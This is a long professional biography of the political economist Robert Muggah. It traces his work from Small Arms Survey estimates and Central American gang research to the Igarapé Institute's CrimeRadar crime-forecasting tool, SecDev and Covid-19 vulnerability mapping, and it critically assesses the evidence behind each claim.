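# Robert Muggah: a professional biography, from small arms research to AI governance

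## Education and the Small Arms Survey

Robert Muggah is a Canadian political economist whose career has taken him from small arms research to city crime data, digital-risk consulting and AI governance. He now specialises in geopolitical risk and in nature and climate policy, according to *Robert Muggah*, a profile by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. He co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, the digital-risk firm SecDev and a third organisation, Bioverse. He also advises governments, international bodies and technology and energy companies. Before most of this work, he spent about a decade in Geneva at the Small Arms Survey, where researchers estimate how many guns exist worldwide and how many people are killed with them.

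Muggah earned a BA from the University of King's College and Dalhousie University in Halifax in 1997 and an MPhil from the Institute of Development Studies at Sussex in 1999. The bookseller Bookswagon's author note, *Robert Muggah*, lists the subjects as international relations and political economy for the BA and development studies for the MPhil. He received his doctorate from Oxford in 2008, after working in Geneva for years.

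### Displacement and the Oxford doctorate

Muggah's thesis very probably dealt with displacement and resettlement in Sri Lanka. His book on that subject, *Relocation Failures in Sri Lanka*, came out the same year he received his doctorate. According to its author notes, he was at Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre on a fellowship from the American Social Science Research Council.

The question behind the book goes back at least to *A Tale of Two Solitudes* (Muggah, 2003), an article published five years earlier. Dams and wars both drive people from their homes, and governments then move some of them into planned camps and settlements. Muggah put the number of people displaced by dams and wars within their own countries since 1990 at more than 130 million, over six times the number of recognised refugees. Different specialists dealt with the two groups. Anthropologists and development planners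 studied people displaced by dams and had World Bank guidelines to work from. Humanitarian agencies handled people who had fled wars and, in his account, valued delivering aid above research. The United Nations' 1998 Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement offered little to people displaced by development and were not legally binding.

After reviewing both literatures, Muggah argued that the two problems are similar in their political economy, in the bureaucratic habits of the agencies in charge, and in how resettled people become poor. To explain this impoverishment, he drew on a checklist by the resettlement scholar Michael Cernea that includes landlessness, joblessness, food insecurity and social disintegration. Muggah had extended the list in earlier work to cover violence, education and political expression.

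In the book he applied the argument to Sri Lanka, which had moved people because of development projects, war and natural disaster, often at the same time. This let him compare all three under a single state. He wanted to know whether international rules and agencies changed what the state did and how resettled people fared. He combined participatory fieldwork with quantitative data, sent drafts to senior analysts at the agencies involved, and removed any detail that officials or soldiers could have used to identify his informants. He concluded that international policy was weak, partly because states interpreted their sovereignty narrowly, and that in Sri Lanka it had, in the words of the book's description on AbeBooks, "unintentionally intensified ethnic segregation and ultimately war."

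That is a strong claim to base on one case. Sri Lanka's war had many causes, and a study of a single country cannot show how much resettlement contributed. The comparison between the three kinds of displacement seems to me more reliable, since the state and its ethnic divisions are the same in all three.

### How the Small Arms Survey counts

Small arms are weapons that one person can carry and use, such as pistols, rifles and light machine guns. In the mid-1990s they barely figured in international diplomacy. The Swiss government and several others set up the Small Arms Survey in 1999 at what was then the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. Small Arms Survey (2002) explained that the project was needed because policymakers, analysts and activists often lacked basic information about how these weapons were made, traded, stored and used, and because remedies such as gun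 buy-backs and export controls had to be assessed. Its first yearbook appeared in 2001, as UN member states were agreeing a Programme of Action against the illicit trade. The project had about 20 staff and more than $6 million a year from ten donor governments, according to the CV of its programme director, Keith Krause (Graduate Institute, 2018).

Few governments publish how many guns their armies own, so the Survey's researchers estimate the numbers from other data. For the 2006 yearbook, they used troop numbers and the age of weapons in 151 countries, along with detailed purchasing records for 32 of them, and projected that the world's militaries acquire around one million small arms a year. The projection is reliable only to the extent that those 32 countries are typical of the other 119. Official figures were a poor alternative because governments had declared only 16 million firearms,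 while Small Arms Survey (2006) estimated that armed forces held at least 200 million.

Deaths are harder to count because the places with the most armed violence often keep the worst records. Armed violence, the Survey's wider subject, is the use of weapons to kill, injure or coerce, in war or outside it. Estimates from the 1990s put deaths from small arms at 500,000 a year, with 300,000 in armed conflict and 200,000 elsewhere. Critics objected that the data from the worst-affected regions were too thin to support such numbers.

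In *Gun violence*, Florquin (2021), who works at the Survey, gives the institution's own account of what it did next. Researchers collected health and criminal justice records of gun homicides and suicides from 110 countries, each with at least one year of data since 1995. To estimate a world total, they applied conservative regional multipliers, in effect assuming that countries without records resemble their neighbours. They arrived at 181,000 to 250,000 gun deaths a year outside war. In 2005, public health researchers in the United States used other techniques and estimated 196,000 to 229,000 for the year 2000.

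The 200,000 figure held up, but the 300,000 figure for conflict deaths was too high. Recorded direct conflict deaths averaged about 52,000 a year between 2004 and 2007. Some of that gap may reflect different years and unrecorded deaths, but the critics had a point. The correction also changed the policy picture by showing that most gun deaths occur outside wars, which makes them a problem for police forces, hospitals and city governments as much as for arms control diplomats.

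Later estimates covered every kind of weapon. Small Arms Survey (2010) cited *The Global Burden of Armed Violence* for a total of 740,000 deaths a year from violence. Of these, 540,000 were direct and 200,000 came from causes such as malnutrition and preventable disease in conflict zones. Muggah edited the 2011 edition of the report series with Krause and Elisa Gilgen (Coursalytics, *Keith Krause*).

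*The small arms problem as arms control* criticises much early work in the field for having no theory, or for amounting to the researcher's favourite idea about what to do. Florquin concedes that small arms researchers have contributed little to the academic literature on gun violence, and that poor data ruled out most of the statistical work common in the United States. He replies that the data have improved, with firearm homicide figures available for 209 countries and territories by 2020, up from 105 in 2004. This addresses the complaint about poor data better than the complaint about theory.

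### Muggah's posts in Geneva

Accounts differ on when he directed research at the Survey. Global Initiative's profile *Robert Muggah* says he was research director from 2000 to 2011, and Small Wars Journal's *Robert Muggah* also says he directed research in those years. Another account says he was on the staff from 1999 but was research director only from 2008 to 2011.

The Survey's publications fit the second version better. The 2002 yearbook's contact list gives Krause as programme director, Peter Batchelor as project director and Muggah as author of the chapter on humanitarian impacts. Krause and Eric Berman, the managing director, edited the 2006 volume, which credits Muggah as co-author of three chapters. Krause's CV also lists responsibility for developing and conducting research from July 1999.

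The author notes for Muggah's *Relocation Failures in Sri Lanka* help to date his change of title. One lists him as a senior researcher and project manager, with no doctorate. Another lists him as research director, with the Oxford doctorate he received in 2008. Most likely, "2000 to 2011" covers his whole time at the Survey, and he was research director only towards the end.

The Global Initiative credits Muggah with chapters in every Small Arms Survey yearbook from 2001 to 2006 and two each in 2009 and 2011. He also co-wrote a chapter in the 2007 yearbook on urbanisation and armed violence, a subject that occupied much of his later career.

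### Why people want guns

Small arms policy had concentrated on limiting supply by controlling exports, securing stockpiles and destroying surplus weapons. In one of his 2006 chapters, Muggah and his co-author Anne-Kathrin Glatz examined demand, classifying it by who wants weapons, why they want them and what means they have of getting them. He and Nicole Haley applied similar thinking to Papua New Guinea. There, as in other places with many guns, a programme that ignores why people arm themselves has little chance of curbing violence.

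Other researchers on the same yearbook worked with hospitals in Brazil and Colombia to compare the cost of treating injuries. Gunshot wounds cost more to treat than blade injuries in all three hospitals they studied. In Cali, the averages were $11,403 for gunshot wounds and $5,628 for blade injuries, adjusted for purchasing power. Florquin reads this as evidence that gun control helps even if attackers switch to knives, because the wounds would be less severe. The comparison is suggestive, but attackers who bring guns may also be more determined to kill, which can't be determined from hospital bills.

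Such costs gave health and finance ministries a reason to care about violence. A later pilot of the same costing approach in Jamaica led to regular monitoring and contributed to national prevention policy.

### Gangs of Central America

Early in his time at the Survey, Muggah studied the effects of small arms misuse in Central America in *Stray Bullets* (Godnick, Muggah and Waszink, 2002). Seven years later, *Gangs of Central America* (Rodgers, Muggah and Stevenson, 2009) examined the causes and costs of gang violence in the region and which interventions made sense. Dennis Rodgers, an anthropologist, had done long fieldwork among gangs in Managua, and Chris Stevenson was a colleague at the Survey.

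They began with homicide rates of around 7.6 per 100,000 people worldwide, more than 20 in the Americas and almost 30 in Central America. Published estimates of the share of these homicides committed by gangs ranged from 10 to 60 per cent.

Officials made strong claims about the gangs despite this much uncertainty. Rodgers and colleagues cited a US Army War College publication that called the gangs a "new urban insurgency" that aimed to depose or control governments, and a State Department official who considered them the region's greatest national security problem. The three researchers thought such statements sensationalist and pointed to a longer list of causes, taken partly from the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime: rapid urbanisation, poverty and inequality, the aftermath of war, weak institutions, and a location on the route of almost 90 per cent of the cocaine bound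 for the United States.

In related work from the same year, Muggah and Rodgers argued that gangs do not set out to overthrow the state, although they can undermine it or take over some of its functions. The distinction matters because governments that see gangs as insurgents send soldiers against them. In *Gangs, urban violence, and security interventions in Central America*, Jütersonke, Muggah and Rodgers (2009) argued that forceful state responses tend to overlook the conditions that produce urban violence and the motives of the people who organise it.

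The main example was *mano dura*, or "firm hand", policing. A coalition of Central American organisations linked these crackdowns to a rise of up to 40 per cent in youth violence in Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras during the policy's first three years. Governments tend to crack down when violence is already rising, so some of the increase might have happened anyway, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy was working.

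Bad data remained the weak point of all this research. Bruneau's *Pandillas and Security in Central America* (*pandillas* are street gangs) gives three reasons. Gang members treat truth as situational, so their testimony is suspect. The people who know them best work for aid-funded organisations, whose reports go to foreign donors and mostly stay unpublished. The research is also dangerous. Rodgers's years in Managua partly answer the first objection, at least for one city. The 2009 paper does not resolve the other two, and its authors were open about how wide the estimates were.

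### After the fighting stops

The gang research also touched on disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR), the programmes that return fighters to civilian life. Muggah has evaluated DDR, stabilisation and violence-reduction programmes in more than 30 countries, according to *Robert Muggah*, a profile by the Norwegian peacebuilding centre NOREF. He also edited a book on dealing with fighters after a war.

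Central American countries had run disarmament and demobilization programmes after their peace agreements. Muggah and Rodgers noted that large numbers of former soldiers and militiamen had only partly reintegrated into civilian life, and suggested that the gang violence connected with demobilization resulted less from the war than from the return to peace. If they were right, cities could remain violent even after a programme had collected its quota of rifles and discharged its fighters.

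Planners therefore needed to understand local violence before they chose a remedy. In 2002 the UN Development Programme hired the Survey to study it in Kosovo. The team interviewed 1,264 people in a face-to-face household survey, held focus groups with different ethnic, age and gender groups, spoke to former combatants, security personnel and teachers, and drew on police and hospital databases. They combined the results into indices of how volatile each area was and how feasible a project there would be, then used these to suggest locations for pilot projects. Because they had only one year of survey data, they could not tell whether more guns had led to more violence over time.

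By the end of the decade, post-war violence was central to the Survey's work. One of the two main themes of Small Arms Survey (2009) was security after wars had formally ended, with case studies of Aceh, Afghanistan and southern Lebanon. Development institutions were also paying more attention to violence. Muggah and Stevenson joined the team behind a World Bank study of violence in Central America, and Serrano-Berthet and Lopez (2011) summarised its findings in *Crime and Violence in Central America: A Development Challenge*.

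## The Igarapé Institute and its crime-data tools

Muggah moved from Geneva to Brazil around the time he left the Small Arms Survey. He and his wife, the Brazilian political scientist Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, set up the Igarapé Institute in Rio de Janeiro to work on violence, drug policy and development. Szabó had been executive secretary of a Brazilian gun control campaign and of the Latin American Commission on Drugs and Democracy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ilona Szabó de Carvalho*.

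Muggah's World Economic Forum biography dates the Igarapé Institute's founding to 2010. The institute's *2012 Activities Report*, written much closer to the event, gives 2011, as does the directory On Think Tanks. The institute had published a seminar report by April 2011, so the founders may well have begun work in 2010.

### Who did what, and who paid

Szabó became executive director and ran the drug policy programme, while Muggah became research director and ran the programme on violence. Eduarda Hamann coordinated a third programme, on international cooperation. The institute had 15 staff in 2012 and more than 45 by the time of its report on 2018 (Igarapé Institute (2019)). Szabó is now its president, and the institute's team page lists Muggah as chief innovation officer.

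The founders call the institute a "think and do tank", meaning that it designs tools and policies with governments, companies and civil society groups, according to the Wilson Center's *Ilona Szabó*, as well as publishing research about them. The same people may build, promote and assess a tool, which matters for the evidence on CrimeRadar below.

The institute's early funding came from the Canadian, Norwegian and British governments, UN bodies, and private donors including the Open Society Foundation and Virgin Unite, the charitable arm of Richard Branson's Virgin group. The 2012 list of supporters, which gives no amounts, also includes Muggah's own firm, SecDev, and the UN mission in Haiti, whose violence-reduction programme the institute assessed. The institute disclosed both relationships, and neither shows that anyone altered a finding, but the mission's support is relevant to reading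 that assessment. In 2014 the institute also won a grant from Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and an award from Google Brazil.

### From drug policy to climate

Drug policy was the most prominent early programme. The institute served as secretariat to the Global Commission on Drug Policy, a group of former presidents, intellectuals and entrepreneurs who wanted governments to reconsider the "war on drugs". In Brazil it coordinated Pense Livre ("Think Free"), a network of 68 young leaders that campaigned for a more humane drug policy.

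Muggah's violence programme was closer to his Geneva work. With Athena Kolbe and Marie Puccio, he ran monthly household surveys in Haitian cities, choosing respondents at random. They estimated that the murder rate in Port-au-Prince rose from 60.9 to 76.2 per 100,000 between February and July 2012, and that a murder left a household with expenses of about 5.5 times the average annual income. The cost estimate was new and useful. The rise is less certain, because murder is rare even at these rates. A survey covering 10,000 people would typically record only seven or eight killings in a year, so one or two more would look like a sharp increase.

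The Igarapé Institute also began working on digital security early, with a 2012 paper by Gustavo Diniz and Muggah on cybercrime in Latin America. Its climate work came later. The institute's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) has chapters on citizen, climate and digital security, on civic space and on building peace, but drug policy no longer has its own chapter. The institute approached the Amazon partly as a crime problem, and in 2020 Muggah, Szabó and others published a paper classifying the environmental crimes committed there.

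Szabó had personally experienced pressure on civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise and criticise. In 2019 Brazil's justice minister, Sergio Moro, appointed her to an advisory council on criminal policy. He then removed her on President Jair Bolsonaro's orders, after Bolsonaro's supporters attacked her online. The institute now describes its field as security, nature and climate in the World Economic Forum's *Igarapé Institute*.

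### The fragile city

Muggah's best-known idea from these years is the fragile city, a city whose authorities can no longer reliably provide security and basic services. The term adapts "fragile state", which development agencies already applied to countries. He presented the idea in a TED talk in Rio in October 2014 and in a *Foreign Affairs* article the following February (CCDP, 2015).

In his talk *How to protect fast-growing cities from failing* (2014), Muggah said that violence had declined worldwide, but many crowded, fast-growing cities had become more dangerous. Conflicts within countries had also replaced wars between them. He blamed a combination of urban growth that outpaces government services and policing, a widening gap between rich and poor, and large numbers of young men without work. Any one of these may be manageable, but together they can overwhelm a city government.

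Muggah later tried to measure how fragile cities are. The institute and its partners scored more than 2,000 cities on indicators such as population growth, unemployment, inequality, pollution, homicide and exposure to natural hazards, and mapped how the scores had changed since 2000. He used the map in his second TED talk, *The biggest risks facing cities*, in 2017. Mayors can use it to compare individual cities, which national averages hide. It is less useful for testing his explanation. Homicide is part of the score, so a city with many murders will look fragile by definition, and the map cannot show that fragility causes murder.

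Fast growth alone clearly doesn't explain urban violence. Shenzhen grew from a cluster of small towns into a city of more than ten million without anything like Rio's violence. Rio is a difficult case too, because by Muggah's own account its murder rate in early 2017 was half what it had been a decade before, although the city remained very unequal. He could fairly reply that the combination of factors matters and that good government can offset it. But then the quality of government explains much of the variation in violence, and it's harder to measure than population growth.

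His remedies follow from the idea that risks cluster. He argues that cities should concentrate police and social programmes on the few places and groups with the most violence, and that struggling cities should learn from ones that have recovered. In *How smart tech helps cities fight terrorism and crime*, Muggah (2018) also recommended street lighting, green spaces, community centres, mixed neighbourhoods and renewal of the poorest districts. To target these measures, a city has to know where its violence happens, which the institute's data tools were meant to show.

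### Arms, homicides and police officers

Mapping Arms Data, from 2012, was the institute's first tool to attract wide attention. The institute built it with Google Ideas, Google's policy unit, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, whose researchers supplied trade records. An interactive globe with more than a million data points showed which countries sold small arms and ammunition to which others. The founders hoped it would inform the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations at the UN in March 2013. It covers only the authorised trade, so it omits trafficked weapons, which are a large part of the problem in Rio.

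The size of the tool's audience is unclear. In its 2012 report, the institute says the tool had more than two million viewers, but elsewhere in the report it cites "hundreds of thousands" of web hits and about 15,500 YouTube views. The larger figure may include people who saw the tool in press coverage.

Homicide Monitor is a similar interactive map that lets users compare murder rates between places. Its data, like the Small Arms Survey's, are limited by poor records in violent places.

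In 2012, the institute began working on phone apps to monitor police officers' conduct, in a project called Smart Policing. It worked with Rio's military police, which in Brazil is the ordinary uniformed force, and with partners in Nairobi and Cape Town. They planned to try the app first with Rio's Pacification Police Units, which the state had stationed in favelas, the city's informal settlements. Britain's development ministry supported the project. Muggah and three co-authors followed it in 2016 with a paper on rules for police body cameras.

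### How CrimeRadar worked

CrimeRadar, the most ambitious of the institute's crime-data tools, forecast crime across metropolitan Rio. Anyone with a phone could see its forecasts, whereas most such systems served only the police. The institute launched it in August 2016, during the Olympics. In *What happens when we can predict crimes before they happen?*, Muggah (2017) called it the world's first public crime-forecasting platform.

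The institute conceived the project and obtained the records. Via Science, a data analytics firm, wrote the forecasting algorithm, and Mosaico, a local software company, designed the app. Most of the data came from the Institute for Public Security, the state agency that publishes Rio's police statistics. Legally Sociable's *The first publicly available "pre-crime" map* (2016), a blog post quoting an interview with Muggah, describes about 14 million crime events from January 2010 to March 2016, including data from the 190 emergency line. A 2018 interview with Cities to Be gives the figure as 16 million, possibly because the team had added records in between.

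They sorted the events into 812 categories and grouped these into three tiers: violent crimes, lesser ones such as theft, and "victimless" offences such as loitering and prostitution. They then divided the map into squares of 250 by 250 metres. The algorithm used the time, place and type of past crimes to give every square a risk score, which the app reduced to a colour-coded scale of 1 to 10. Forecasts covered the coming week, and users could check a destination by day and time. A second screen showed where crimes had occurred over the past 12 months.

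Muggah traced the mathematics of crime forecasting to seismology. An earthquake raises the chance of further quakes nearby for a while, and a burglary can do the same for burglaries. In its standard form, the model is:

λ(s, t) = μ(s) + Σ g(s − sᵢ, t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the expected rate of crime at place s and time t. μ is the place's background risk, which might reflect a nightclub or a badly lit street. The sum adds a contribution g from every earlier crime i, which shrinks with distance and time. A square can therefore score high because it's always dangerous or because a crime has just happened nearby.

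It is unclear how closely CrimeRadar followed this formula. Muggah described the platform as open source and criticised vendors for selling police departments black boxes. But in *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, a case study for a UN smart-cities programme, Aguirre, Badran and Muggah (2019) wrote that Via Science had used its proprietary software architecture. The public could therefore see the forecasts but not fully inspect how they were produced.

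In the records, crime peaked at four in the afternoon, except on Fridays and Saturdays, when it peaked late at night. About 80 per cent of lethal violence took place in less than 2 per cent of street blocks. This is partly because Rio had roughly 1,000 murders a year and many thousands of blocks, so most blocks would have had none even if the killings had been scattered at random. Robbery is better evidence of concentration because it is much more common. Half of all robberies in metropolitan Rio in 2016 occurred in 2 per cent of its area, according to CDFAI's *Rio's fight against crime relies on data crunching*, an article on a separate police database that the institute helped the state to build.

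### What "85 per cent accuracy" meant

Muggah said in 2016 that CrimeRadar had "over an 85 percent accuracy of mirroring risk against actual events". He did not explain what counted as a match, and without that the number means little. If robberies occur in ten of a map's 1,000 squares on a given night, a forecast of no robberies anywhere would be useless, yet correct for 99 per cent of the squares.

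A better measure is the share of crimes that fall inside the areas a system flags, compared with the share an experienced analyst would catch by flagging an equal area. Police in Kent, England, made a comparison like this for PredPol, a commercial system. *Future Crime* (Aguirre, Badran and Muggah, 2019) reports that 8.5 per cent of crimes fell in PredPol's boxes and 5 per cent in the analysts'. That is a real improvement, but PredPol still missed more than nine in ten crimes.

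There is little evidence about CrimeRadar's users. Muggah mentioned a survey of "dozens" of them, who said it had helped them decide how to move around the city. He also mentioned interest from mayors of cities as far apart as Malmö and Quito. By July 2019, less than three years after the public forecasts began, the institute had stopped updating the data and the algorithm. The website was still online, with a notice that the predictions were out of date.

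The same three authors were much more enthusiastic in the UN case study, which appeared three months later. They credited CrimeRadar with better use of police, safer residents, more economic activity, a better image for Rio and lower carbon emissions from reduced patrolling, but gave no figures for any of these. They also wrote that the evidence on crime prediction in general was mixed and that only statistical evaluations, including randomised trials, could determine its effects. By that standard, the benefits they list for Rio are unproven.

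In 2018 the institute began developing a version for the military police of Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil, to help commanders plan patrols. The following year it was also expanding its crime-prediction work in South Africa, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2020). On its website, the institute still offers the police version to other departments on request.

### The feedback problem

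Wrong forecasts mattered more once the tools were meant for police rather than residents. A wrong forecast might send a tourist down a different street, but police who act on one change the data used to make the next forecast.

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 crimes a month. The police have ten patrols and, out of habit, send six to A and four to B. Each patrol records five crimes a month, so the database shows 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. Commanders respond by moving one patrol a month to the district with more recorded crime. The count becomes 35 to 15, then 40 to 10. After four moves, all ten patrols are in A, which has 50 recorded crimes while B has none, even though actual crime has not changed in either district.

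Residents of A now face more stops and arrests than people in B who behave the same way. If A is poor or mostly Black, the software has made an old policing habit look like a neutral finding. Muggah accepted this point, writing in 2018 that predictive tools carry "an inherent risk of producing vicious feedback loops" because biased officers help produce the data.

The best answer in *Future Crime* is to label every incident by whether a citizen reported it or an officer found it on patrol. Suppose residents of districts A and B each phone in 40 crimes a month. A forecast based only on these calls would treat the districts equally and would not shift patrols towards A. But if people in B distrust the police and phone in only 20, the call data would be misleading too. Aguirre and colleagues recognised this and advised departments to make sure residents of every neighbourhood trust and use the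 emergency line. They also cited research showing that citizens' reports reduce runaway feedback but do not eliminate it.

CrimeRadar's data varied in how much they depended on where police patrolled. Emergency calls are less affected, and murders are usually recorded regardless of where police patrol, but police mostly record loitering and prostitution where they go looking for them.

For the public version, the institute removed unreliable data, including records from places with chronically poor services. This was a sensible precaution, but it gave people in those places less information about their own risks. It also makes it harder to interpret Muggah's finding that several richer neighbourhoods were comparatively dangerous.

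The institute also planned to publish a "social impact statement" on the police version. Before using that version, departments would have to agree to offer people a way to seek redress, explain predictions in plain terms, record sources of error, prevent discriminatory effects and allow outside audits. The Igarapé Institute's CrimeRadar page lists the institute as primarily accountable for the audits and the police department for the other four conditions, so police are responsible for the fairness of an algorithm they did not write. The institute also tests for fairness, but most departments would struggle to check the results.

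CrimeRadar avoids one serious danger because it scores places rather than people. Chicago's police listed individuals at high risk of gun violence. Researchers at the Rand Corporation, a US research institute, found that people on the list were no more likely than others to be shot, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because officers used the list to look for suspects.

### Can data cut crime by 40 per cent?

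In his 2018 article for the World Economic Forum, Muggah took the risk of feedback loops seriously but also made his boldest claim for the technology. Citing the consulting firm McKinsey, he wrote that well-used data tools could lower crime incidents "by as much as 40%".

The McKinsey Global Institute's *Smart cities* gives a narrower estimate, that assault, robbery, burglary and car theft could fall by 30 to 40 per cent if a city deployed a range of applications "to their maximum effect". These include gunshot detectors, surveillance and home security systems as well as crime mapping and prediction. No city had achieved this reduction. *Future Crime* cites a much lower figure from the same McKinsey research for predictive policing alone, between 9.7 and 11.1 per cent.

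Aguirre and colleagues also collected results from individual cities. The largest reductions come from places where nobody carried out a proper evaluation.

| Place and system | Kind of evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, US (PILOT) | Randomised field experiment | No detectable reduction compared with control districts |
| Los Angeles (PredPol) | Randomised trial by PredPol's founders | Average 7.4% reduction |
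| Kent, UK (PredPol) | Operational review | 4% reduction during a pilot |
| Milan (KeyCrime) | Quasi-random comparison | 18% fewer robberies |
| Baden-Württemberg, Germany (PRECOBS) | Evaluation by a Max Planck Institute | Moderate effect on burglary |
| Richmond, US (IBM software) | Reported results, no evaluation | Murder down 32%, robbery down 3% |
| La Plata, Argentina | Reported results, no evaluation | 40% reduction in identified hot spots |

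The result in La Plata matches the 40 per cent figure, but police tend to choose hot spots after a period of high crime, and crime in such places often falls again whatever the police do. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to separate that decline from the effect of the forecasts.

Good evidence supports sending more police to hot spots. Trends Group's *Smart Cities and Safe Streets* cites meta-analyses in which crime fell by 10 to 20 per cent at the treated places, often with some benefit to the surrounding streets. The citywide effect is smaller. If hot spots account for half of a city's crime, a 20 per cent cut there lowers the total by 10 per cent. A department can also find its hot spots with an ordinary map, so the benefit of machine learning is only its improvement over that map. *Future Crime* advises some smaller forces to hire an analyst and use free software instead of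 buying an expensive system. Better street lighting in New York cut serious outdoor crime at night by 36 per cent, one of the larger effects found in a randomised trial.

On this evidence, prediction could plausibly reduce crime by around 10 per cent where police act on the forecasts, but not by 40 per cent. The institute planned a randomised trial in Santa Catarina for 2020 that would have tested the claim on its own tool, measuring crime, displacement to other areas, response times and public trust in the police. Its CrimeRadar page gives no results from that trial. The page repeats the 40 per cent figure without a source and attributes the reduction to crime mapping and prediction alone.

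## SecDev, advisory work and academic posts

Alongside his work at the Igarapé Institute, Muggah has been a principal of the SecDev Group, a Canadian consultancy that advises governments and companies on digital and geopolitical risk. The name is short for "security and development". Much of the group's work is open-source intelligence, which means assessments based on material anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, satellite images and public records.

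According to SecDev's own history, Rafal Rohozinski, Deirdre Collings and Muggah founded the firm in 2007. Wikipedia's *The SecDev Group* gives 2006 and credits only Rohozinski and Collings, while Rohozinski calls himself "the founder" in the World Economic Forum's *Rafal Rohozinski*. The firm grew out of a research group that Rohozinski directed at Cambridge, which may explain both the earlier date and his claim. Muggah was still at the Small Arms Survey in Geneva, so SecDev was probably not his main job in its first years. One of its early projects, helping the OECD write guidance on reducing armed violence, was in his field.

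SecDev became known for Rohozinski's work on censorship and espionage. Its staff worked with Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to investigate GhostNet, a Chinese cyber-espionage operation against the Tibetan government in exile and 130 other targets. The firm later built intelligence tools for US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps, and ran information security for Canada's capital. It has also advised Facebook and TikTok on limiting the harm that violent extremist groups do on their platforms. In 2022 it opened a practice on urban security, climate change and the green transition, which Muggah leads.

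The Group set up the SecDev Foundation, a separate non-profit run by Collings, in 2011 to keep its commercial contracts apart from its work on protecting vulnerable people online. The Foundation teaches digital safety, especially to women and young people, and depends on grants. K4DM's *The SecDev Foundation* (2021) lists Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the US State Department's human rights bureau among its funders, and GlobalGiving's *The SecDev Foundation* lists Freedom House and the Open Society Foundations. The separation is useful because an activist in a war zone might well hesitate to take security advice from a supplier of military intelligence tools, but it is only partial, since the two bodies share a name and founders.

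### Which title belongs where

Biographies call Muggah co-founder, principal, director or research director of SecDev, often without distinguishing the company from the charity. His title at the SecDev Group is "principal". Global Observatory, a publication of the International Peace Institute, used that title in an interview from before 2015, and the Robert Bosch Academy in Berlin still used it for his fellowship there in 2025.

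OpenCanada lists Muggah as co-founder of the SecDev Group and research director of the SecDev Foundation. Its note mentions an advisory role that he took up in 2018, so he apparently still held the Foundation post then. A Global Initiative biography from 2014 or later describes him as directing both research and policy at the Foundation. He was also research director of the Igarapé Institute in the same years, which makes the two posts easy to confuse.

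It is less clear whether he co-founded the Foundation. Americas Quarterly credits him with co-founding both the Group and the Foundation, but according to SecDev's history, the Group created the Foundation. As one of the Group's founders, he may have helped create it either way.

### Gangs and protesters online

The SecDev project closest to Muggah's earlier research examined how gangs, protesters and governments in Latin America were using the internet. The SecDev Foundation and the Igarapé Institute ran it jointly with IDRC funding, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *SecDev Group launches Open Empowerment Project in Latin America*. At the time, more than 40 per cent of the region's people were online, and almost two-thirds of them were under 35.

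In a 2012 project document, the SecDev Foundation explained why the project focused on Latin America. Governments in the Middle East and Asia often restricted the internet to stay in power. Latin American governments were mostly elected, and the pressure to police the internet came mainly from gangs and drug trafficking. Researchers could therefore study how a state might fight crime online without closing the internet to everyone else.

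Teams did fieldwork in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador and Mexico. They found gangs and traffickers using online platforms to recruit members, threaten officials and residents, extort money and hire contract killers, according to the Igarapé Institute's *Cyberspace & Open Empowerment in Latin America* (2013). Citizens were also organising online, through movements such as Mexico's YoSoy132 and sites such as Blog del Narco. Governments were using the internet in their own administration and writing new laws to police it. Muggah and Rohozinski edited the results as *Open Empowerment* (2016), and the institute warned in its announcement of the book that the crackdown could stifle digital freedoms.

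Fieldwork like this can establish that gangs do these things, but it is weaker evidence of how much difference the internet makes. The 2013 note describes a "stark rise" in cyber-enabled crime, but internet use was growing faster in Latin America than anywhere else, and some rise would have followed from that alone. A gang that recruits on social media may also be doing online what it used to do on the street. To show that the internet had made gangs stronger, the researchers would have needed to compare them with gangs in similar areas or periods with less internet use.

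### Mapping vulnerability to Covid-19

Muggah's work on cities turned to epidemics in March 2020. He and Rebecca Katz, who directs a centre for global health security at Georgetown University, pointed out that nobody had mapped how well prepared cities were for epidemics, and proposed an index (Muggah and Katz, 2020). They expected cities with deep inequality and many poor residents to be more vulnerable than richer, less crowded ones.

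SecDev then built a dashboard on a related idea, although it compares neighbourhoods within a city instead of whole cities. Georgetown was among the supporters listed in the SecDev Group's *Pandemic Preparedness and Recovery Dashboard*. The model was a social vulnerability index from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which uses 15 variables. SecDev used more than 40, covering health, income, demography, lifestyle and internet access. The World Economic Forum's *Interactive maps reveal urban vulnerability and resilience to COVID-19* compares the five most vulnerable areas in several cities with the five most resilient. These are the average counts per area, up to February 2021 in Bristol and August 2021 in the American cities:

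| City | All areas | Five most vulnerable | Five most resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 561 infections, 10 deaths | 639 infections, 19 deaths | 280 infections, 5 deaths |
| Chicago | 382 infections, 7.4 deaths | Infections close to the average | 226 infections, 3 deaths |
| Bristol | 115 infections, 1.9 deaths | 163 infections, 3 deaths | 107 infections, 2 deaths |

The Los Angeles results fit the theory well. In Chicago, the resilient areas did much better than average, but the vulnerable ones had roughly average numbers of infections, so the scores identified safe places better than dangerous ones. Bristol had too few deaths to support any conclusion. Its five vulnerable areas had 15 deaths, three per area, against ten in the resilient areas, and chance could easily produce that gap. SecDev also reported raw counts without adjusting for each area's population or age profile,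 and age strongly affects the risk of dying from Covid-19.

The practical case for the dashboard is stronger where it shows something a health department might miss. In the parts of Los Angeles with the weakest digital access, 63 per cent of residents had broadband, compared with 86 per cent in the best-connected areas, a gap that would matter to an official planning to take vaccine bookings online. The published comparisons do not test whether 40 indicators find at-risk neighbourhoods better than a simple map of income.

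### Professor, fellow and adviser

Muggah has mostly taught international relations. He was a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) when Global Observatory interviewed him. According to NOREF, he has also taught courses at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, which houses the Small Arms Survey, and was a research associate at the institute's centre on conflict and peacebuilding. His 2020 World Bank biography also lists him as faculty at Singularity University, a Californian company that runs courses on new technology for executives. That role is close to his consulting, since a conference biography from the same year includes leadership training among the services he provided at SecDev.

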